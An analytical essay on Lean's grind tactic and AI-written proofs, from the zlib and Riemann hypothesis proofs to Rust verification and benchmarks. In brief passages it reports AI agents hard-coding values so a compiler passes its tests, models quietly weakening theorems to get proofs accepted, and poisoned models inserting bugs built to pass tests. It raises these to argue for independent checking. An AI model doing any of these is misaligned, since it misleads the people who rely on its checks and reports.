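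When one agent got stuck, de Moura told it to read the grind documentation. The agent downloaded it and was then able to continue. This is only one incident, but it suggests that pointing a model to documentation could help, and that would take much less work than training it to write annotations. De Moura seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since his list of improvements after the experiment includes guides that teach Claude to use `[grind]` and `[simp]`, more examples, and error messages that link to the documentation.

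Radix shows that a capable model can use grind, but not how much grind helped. Nobody ran the same ten agents without grind, and they might have finished anyway with a few hundred more lines. There doesn't seem to be a published test of one model on the same problems with and without grind. Wang and colleagues tested learned policies meant to improve grind's own search, so their work doesn't measure how much grind helps a model.

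The first prediction seems partly right because some AI systems were using grind within about six months, but it's unclear whether grind had become a key tactic for them. The second prediction has less support. The uses of grind that de Moura describes in Radix are ordinary calls that close a case, and he doesn't mention the agents using the interactive mode. That mode matters to his argument because it would let a model guide grind's decisions when a single call isn't enough.

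### The case that language models are enough

Adam Langley takes the opposing view in *We have proof automation now*, published on ImperialViolet in July 2026. He argues that language models are themselves the proof automation, so the strength of Lean's tactics is becoming unimportant. He reasons that once a theorem's statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, as long as there is one. If a model can easily produce a 500-line proof and the kernel accepts it, a one-line proof isn't much more valuable.

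Langley tested this on a decompressor for Zstandard, a compression format. The format uses a table of states, each of which stands for a symbol and leads to a range of possible next states. He wanted a proof that the table has the right size, that each symbol gets the right number of states, and that every step leads to a valid state. The proof also had to show that, for each symbol in use and each target state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that target. Several language models could prove all this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20-a-month subscription. They first had to change his table-building code, because its imperative style made proofs harder.

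A researcher at Galois, a company that works on software verification, had reached a similar view in 2025. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, they describe using Claude Code, a general coding agent, to formalize an old paper on concurrent programs. They found grind useful when it worked, but only for a limited range of problems. They predicted a "bitter lesson" for formal methods, in which general AI makes much careful, specialized work obsolete. At the time, though, they thought the project had taken longer with Claude than it would have by hand.

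What may be the best objection to the game comparison also comes from the Galois post, which points out that proving individual theorems is only a small part of formalization. Much of the work is choosing definitions, breaking large theorems into smaller ones, and rebuilding everything when an early choice turns out to be wrong. A stronger tactic helps a model prove theorems but doesn't help it recognize that an early choice was wrong. Claude did benefit from a tool that let it inspect the proof state and search the code, which gave it more information and left the reasoning to the model.

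Models have become much stronger since then. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a project people had expected to take years. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean. A team that can produce that much proof so quickly has less reason to worry about using fifty steps when one would be enough.

Still, Langley's own work partly supports de Moura. The short proofs in his July post end with `simp` and `omega`, a decision procedure for integer arithmetic, so the automation he praises includes tactics. When he tried to verify optimized assembly code, one small example that relied on `bv_decide` needed more memory than his computer had. The approach worked for tiny functions, but neither he nor several language models could get it to scale without a better tool.

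By November 2026, Langley had built an experimental programming language, which he describes in *Proof automation in a language* (2026). Its compiler generates logical conditions that must hold for a program to be correct. A small example that reads and writes a data format produces 149 conditions. The compiler sends each one to Z3, and then to cvc5 if Z3 times out. If a solver finds that the condition holds, Lean's automation tries to prove it from the hypotheses the solver needed. A language model writes the proof only if that automation also times out. Langley doesn't say whether the Lean automation includes grind.

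His experience also weakens the claim that a proof's contents don't matter. If the store of checked results is lost, Lean can take several hours to recheck a medium-sized program, even though the proofs already exist. A long proof may take little effort to write but still take a long time to check, each time someone has to check it.

Older methods have also beaten language models on some problems. In *Discussion*, a chat thread started by Gadgil (2026), Shreyas Srinivas recalled that classical automatic provers excelled in the Equational Theories Project, while language models were almost useless. The project, which worked out which algebraic laws imply which others, began in 2024, so today's models might do much better. Siddhartha Gadgil, who works on combining AI with Lean, replied that he relies on grind and other symbolic tools to complete proofs in his own work.

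### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Macbeth's talk quotes a nightmare that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described in 2023, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of code no human can understand. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument.

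This is strong evidence that an AI prover can prove a very hard theorem without producing a compact proof. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. Volunteers tried to shrink it by deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

A few days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite with about 76,000 lines of code. It builds in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine that already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. The rewrite supports de Moura's view that compact proofs are worth having. It also suggests that the first proof doesn't have to be compact, because a model can find a long proof and help shorten it afterwards.

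We can't learn much about grind from either version. A rewrite can be shorter because it has better definitions, replaces many similar lemmas with one general lemma, or uses stronger tactics, and we can't separate these effects using the line counts. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original code, includes a chart of the tactics used in that code. But even a high count for grind would show only that Claude had used it, and Claude might have found the proof without it.

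## Whether built-in automation makes generated code cheaper to verify

In his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura argues that AI now produces code faster than people can review it. Review was never very reliable, and reviewers missed Heartbleed, a serious bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, for two years. Tests are easier to run at scale, but an incorrect program can pass them. De Moura's example is a C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. By his account, it hard-codes values to satisfy its tests. Hard-coding doesn't work against a proof, because a proof covers every input.

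The time needed to write proofs was the obstacle to verifying code. Langley's ImperialViolet post cites the retrospective on seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. De Moura gives the same ratio in an interview, The Peterman Pod's *Creator of Lean*. At that ratio, a program that takes a month to write needs ten months of proof. If AI writes the program in a day, the total falls only from eleven months to ten. AI therefore also has to reduce the time spent writing proofs and repairing them after each change to the code.

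There is good evidence that built-in automation reduces the work of verifying generated code, though better models can evidently reduce it a great deal without grind. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a talk at the University of Washington, describes how Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of the Move smart-contract language in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports a 7,800-line compiler proof that Claude wrote in about four days, when a comparable proof had taken its author several months by hand. Claude wrote that proof in Rocq, another proof assistant, which doesn't have grind.

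De Moura expects that once general-purpose models can write proofs, the bottleneck will be the platform: how much feedback it gives the model, how strong its tactics are, and how much its library already contains.

De Moura also wants the checker to be independent of the AI. A company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest, and an attacker who poisoned a model's training data could make it insert bugs designed to pass the tests. Lean's kernel is separate from any AI. Other people have written their own kernels in Rust and in Lean itself, so a bug in one may show up as a disagreement with another. De Moura works for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, a large donor to the nonprofit that develops Lean, so he has a stake in the choice of platform, but his argument for a separate checker would apply equally well to Rocq.

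### The zlib experiment

The essay's main evidence is an experiment by Morrison, who asked Claude to convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran it against zlib's existing tests, and stated and proved its key properties. The last step was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the first. In the interview, de Moura says that the conversion and the main proof took a week and that the optimization was still under way.

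The main theorem states that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, as long as the data is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte). De Moura calls the limit an artifact of how Claude built the proof. A common way to show that a function terminates is to give it a counter, known as fuel, that falls with each step. The proof then has to show that the fuel doesn't run out, and Claude chose a size limit that was enough to prove this. In June 2026, slides from the Lean FRO, the nonprofit behind Lean, gave a revised theorem. The decompressor now takes a maximum output size chosen by the caller, and the theorem covers any data that fits within it.

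The result wasn't entirely new. Senjak (2018) had already proved in a doctoral thesis, using Coq (now Rocq), that a compressor for Deflate, zlib's core format, was the inverse of the decompressor. Such a proof now needed much less human work.

The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because two functions that copied their input would satisfy it. The evidence that the Lean version compresses data and can read files from other zlib programs comes from the tests. The theorem doesn't cover corrupted files either, because it describes the decompressor only on output from the matching compressor. It also doesn't protect people who still use the C library. That library's release notes, zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, list a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32K buffer.

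*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes testing the Lean version with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. About 106 million runs found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find a crash in the archive parser, which nobody had verified, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size a program requests. For a request of 2⁶⁴ - 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and can then read far more data into them. A stronger tactic wouldn't have caught this, because proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works.

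The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can verify realistic code with little effort, but it isn't evidence for grind. The essay never mentions grind, and in later talks de Moura presents zlib and grind separately and doesn't credit the tactic with any part of the proof. Claude may have used grind, but nobody has reported how much it helped.

### Where grind enters program verification

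Langley's Lean decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard command-line tool, so moving everything into Lean isn't always attractive. Microsoft and Google have instead verified code that stays in Rust. For this, a tool called a verification condition generator turns the code and its specification into logical statements that a person or program then has to prove.

Suppose a loop reads elements 0 to n - 1 of an array of length n, using a counter i. Whoever verifies it supplies an invariant, a fact that holds before every pass, such as i ≤ n. The generator then asks for proofs that

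- 0 ≤ n, so the invariant holds at the start
- if i ≤ n and the loop continues because i < n, then i is a valid index
- under the same conditions, i + 1 ≤ n, so the invariant still holds after the pass.

These conditions suit grind's integer solver. A real program produces many more of them, and most are about as dull.

The usual tool for Rust is Aeneas, which translates Rust code into Lean functions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how Aeneas handles a function that changes an array in place. The Lean version takes the old array and returns a new one, and its result type allows for a panic, Rust's term for a controlled crash. This works because Rust's ownership rules restrict which parts of a program can change the same data. The proofs can therefore mostly ignore pointers.

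De Moura describes how Jonathan Protzenko of Google used Aeneas on jxl-rs, a Rust rewrite of the JPEG XL image codec. Rust normally checks each array index and panics if it's out of range. One part of jxl-rs uses `unchecked_get`, which skips that check, so a bad index could read memory outside the array. Protzenko proved that the index is always in range, using grind, `scalar_tac` and `bv_tac`. He wrote that such proofs are highly automated "with suitable annotations and judicious usage of grind", and that the user can still step in.

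This is the most direct evidence that grind helps with production code, but it is one expert's account of one safety property, and it doesn't include a time for the same proof without grind. Cryspen has a similar example. Its tool hax also translates Rust into Lean, then writes out the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof. In Cryspen's sample verification of `barrett_reduce`, a small arithmetic function, the finished proof uses a condition generator and grind.

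In Microsoft's verification of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, Lean tactics handle the routine conditions and AI agents write and repair proofs. The first release has complete proofs for the Rust code of two algorithms, ML-KEM and SHA-3, which Microsoft already uses in preview builds of Windows. Microsoft says this "changes the economics of verification", but gives no figures and doesn't mention grind. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) also extract Rust cryptography into Lean, and rely on two specialized AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, to complete the proofs.

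### How many conditions grind can prove

He and his colleagues compared grind with their own tool, crush, on 754 verification conditions from four suites. They limited each call to an external solver to five seconds and each tactic to a million "heartbeats", Lean's measure of computational work. The table counts only proofs that Lean's kernel accepted.

| Suite | Conditions | Proved by grind | Proved by crush |
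|---|---|---|---|
| Curated (varied Lean goals) | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Cashmere (program verification) | 38 | 19 | 38 |
| Velvet (program verification) | 504 | 444 | 472 |
| PLean (distributed protocols) | 192 | 162 | 164 |
| Total | 754 | 641 (85.0%) | 693 (91.9%) |

They wrote the Curated suite themselves, but leaving it out barely changes either percentage. The larger worry is that people who build a tool tend to know how to get the best out of it, but may not know how to do the same with its rivals. They also don't break grind's failures down by type of goal, so it's hard to tell whether grind mostly lacked a theory, a good annotation or enough time for case splits, or why it did so badly on Cashmere.

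grind was much faster. On the Velvet conditions that both tools proved, it took 26 milliseconds on average, against 461 for crush. It also proved nine conditions that crush missed, so running grind first and crush on whatever remains would have proved 702 of the 754, or 93%. The difference matters in practice. If those rates held for Langley's small example with 149 conditions, grind alone would leave about 22 for a model or a person to prove, and the combination would leave about 10.

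crush itself depends on Lean's built-in tactics. It can replay the external solver's proof step by step, but this alone produced only 241 kernel-checked proofs. For the other 452, crush did much what Langley's compiler does, and asked tactics such as grind or `omega` to find a proof from the facts the solver had used. The solver's main contribution in those cases was choosing the relevant facts, which matters because extra theorems can make grind fail. He and colleagues don't report how many of the 452 proofs came from grind.

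### When producing the conditions is the slow part

A fast tactic is of limited use if Lean takes too long to generate the conditions to be proved. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that in mathematics, a short statement like Fermat's Last Theorem can need an enormous proof. Software verification tends to involve huge statements with shallow proofs, so much of the work is manipulating large expressions.

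Andres Erbsen of Google reduced this to a small challenge. A program reads a number into b and copies it to a. It then repeats two commands n times: a := a + a, then a := a - b. If the number is v, each round takes a from v to 2v and back, so a always ends at v. Each round is trivial to verify, but with Lean's standard framework for writing tactics, the total verification time grows faster than n.

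Each command adds an update to the expression that records the program's variables. If Lean reprocessed the whole expression after each command, 1,000 commands would take about 500,000 units of work (1 + 2 + ... + 1,000) instead of 1,000. grind can't fix this by proving the final conditions faster. According to the Lean slides, Adam Chlipala's group had documented the same scaling problem in Rocq.

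The Lean developers responded with SymM, a framework for tools that have to prove thousands of conditions. It is designed to apply theorems efficiently, share the repeated parts of large expressions, and reuse the data that `simp` and `grind` have built up instead of rebuilding it for each condition. On a version of Erbsen's challenge, SymM's running time grew linearly up to n = 1,000.

They also tried it on Velvet, a verifier inside Lean modelled on Dafny, an established language for writing verified programs. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny. After an intern moved it to SymM, Velvet was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. These results, from June 2026, are preliminary and don't measure how much human work a proof needs. But they suggest that a verifier can be fast even if it produces proofs for a small kernel to check, which leaves users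 with much less software to trust than Dafny does.

It's unclear how much of the speed-up is due to grind. According to an earlier description, verse-lab's *Velvet* sent verification conditions to the external solvers cvc5 and Z3. Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues (2026) likewise describe SMT automation, with interactive Lean proofs for whatever it can't handle. Verse-lab's later description refers instead to "SMT-inspired proof automation", which sounds like grind. If the prover changed along with the framework, the benchmarks don't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

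The hardest planned test is Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust implementation. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO are running it together and intend to combine Aeneas, grind, SymM and AI. According to the June slides, verifying something as large as Signal would be "too slow and painful" without SymM. The slides list the project's components but no completed proofs, so the project is not yet evidence that the combination works at that scale.

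### The cost of a good specification

Automating proofs matters less if the hard part of verification is stating what the program should do. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that the specification is "not the most painful part", and that writing and maintaining the proofs was worse. That was surely true when proofs took ten times as long as the program. But as AI does more of the proving, the specification becomes a larger share of the remaining work, and he predicts in his own essay that writing specifications will become the core engineering discipline.

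De Moura's main suggestion for reducing the work of specification is to use a simple, inefficient program as the specification. The user and the AI write a version that is easy to understand, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. AWS does something similar for Cedar, its language for access rules. Cedar's Lean model is about a tenth the size of the production Rust code, and AWS compares the two on about 100 million random inputs every night. This tests whether they agree but doesn't prove it. AWS has also proved properties of the model, such as that a single applicable "forbid" rule always blocks a request.

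The suggestion works best when only the output matters. One of de Moura's examples is an encryption library whose running time varies with the secret key, which can let an attacker work out the key. A fast version could match the simple program on every input and still have this flaw, so the user would need a separate specification for timing. The simple program can also be wrong, and a fast version proved equivalent to it would then produce the same wrong outputs.

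De Moura expects AI to draft specifications, but says a person must still read the formal statement and confirm that it's what they meant. Microsoft's engineers make this easier by copying the structure of the published standard, loop by loop, so that reviewers can compare the specification and the standard side by side. They also run the specification on the standard's official test cases. Most software has no published standard to copy, and even where one exists, mistakes can get through. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM in libcrux, a verified cryptography library that doesn't use Lean for these proofs. The firm was in a public dispute with the library's makers at the time.

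De Moura argues that trying to prove a specification exposes wrong assumptions. This works when the specification requires something the program doesn't do, because the proof then fails, and grind's report may suggest a counterexample. But a specification that requires too little can go unnoticed, because a weaker statement is easier to prove. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to get a proof through. Stronger automation doesn't help, since grind will prove the weak version just as readily.

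Testing a specification can help show whether it is too weak. In a post about AI-written specifications for Lean programs, Proofs and Intuitions (2026) reports that random testing helped find specifications that were too weak in 10% of the cases in leading benchmarks for verified code generation. Velvet can also turn a specification into a test and run it on random inputs before anyone attempts a proof. For the zlib theorem, though, a random test of the round trip would pass for two functions that only copy their input, so someone still has to notice that the theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller.
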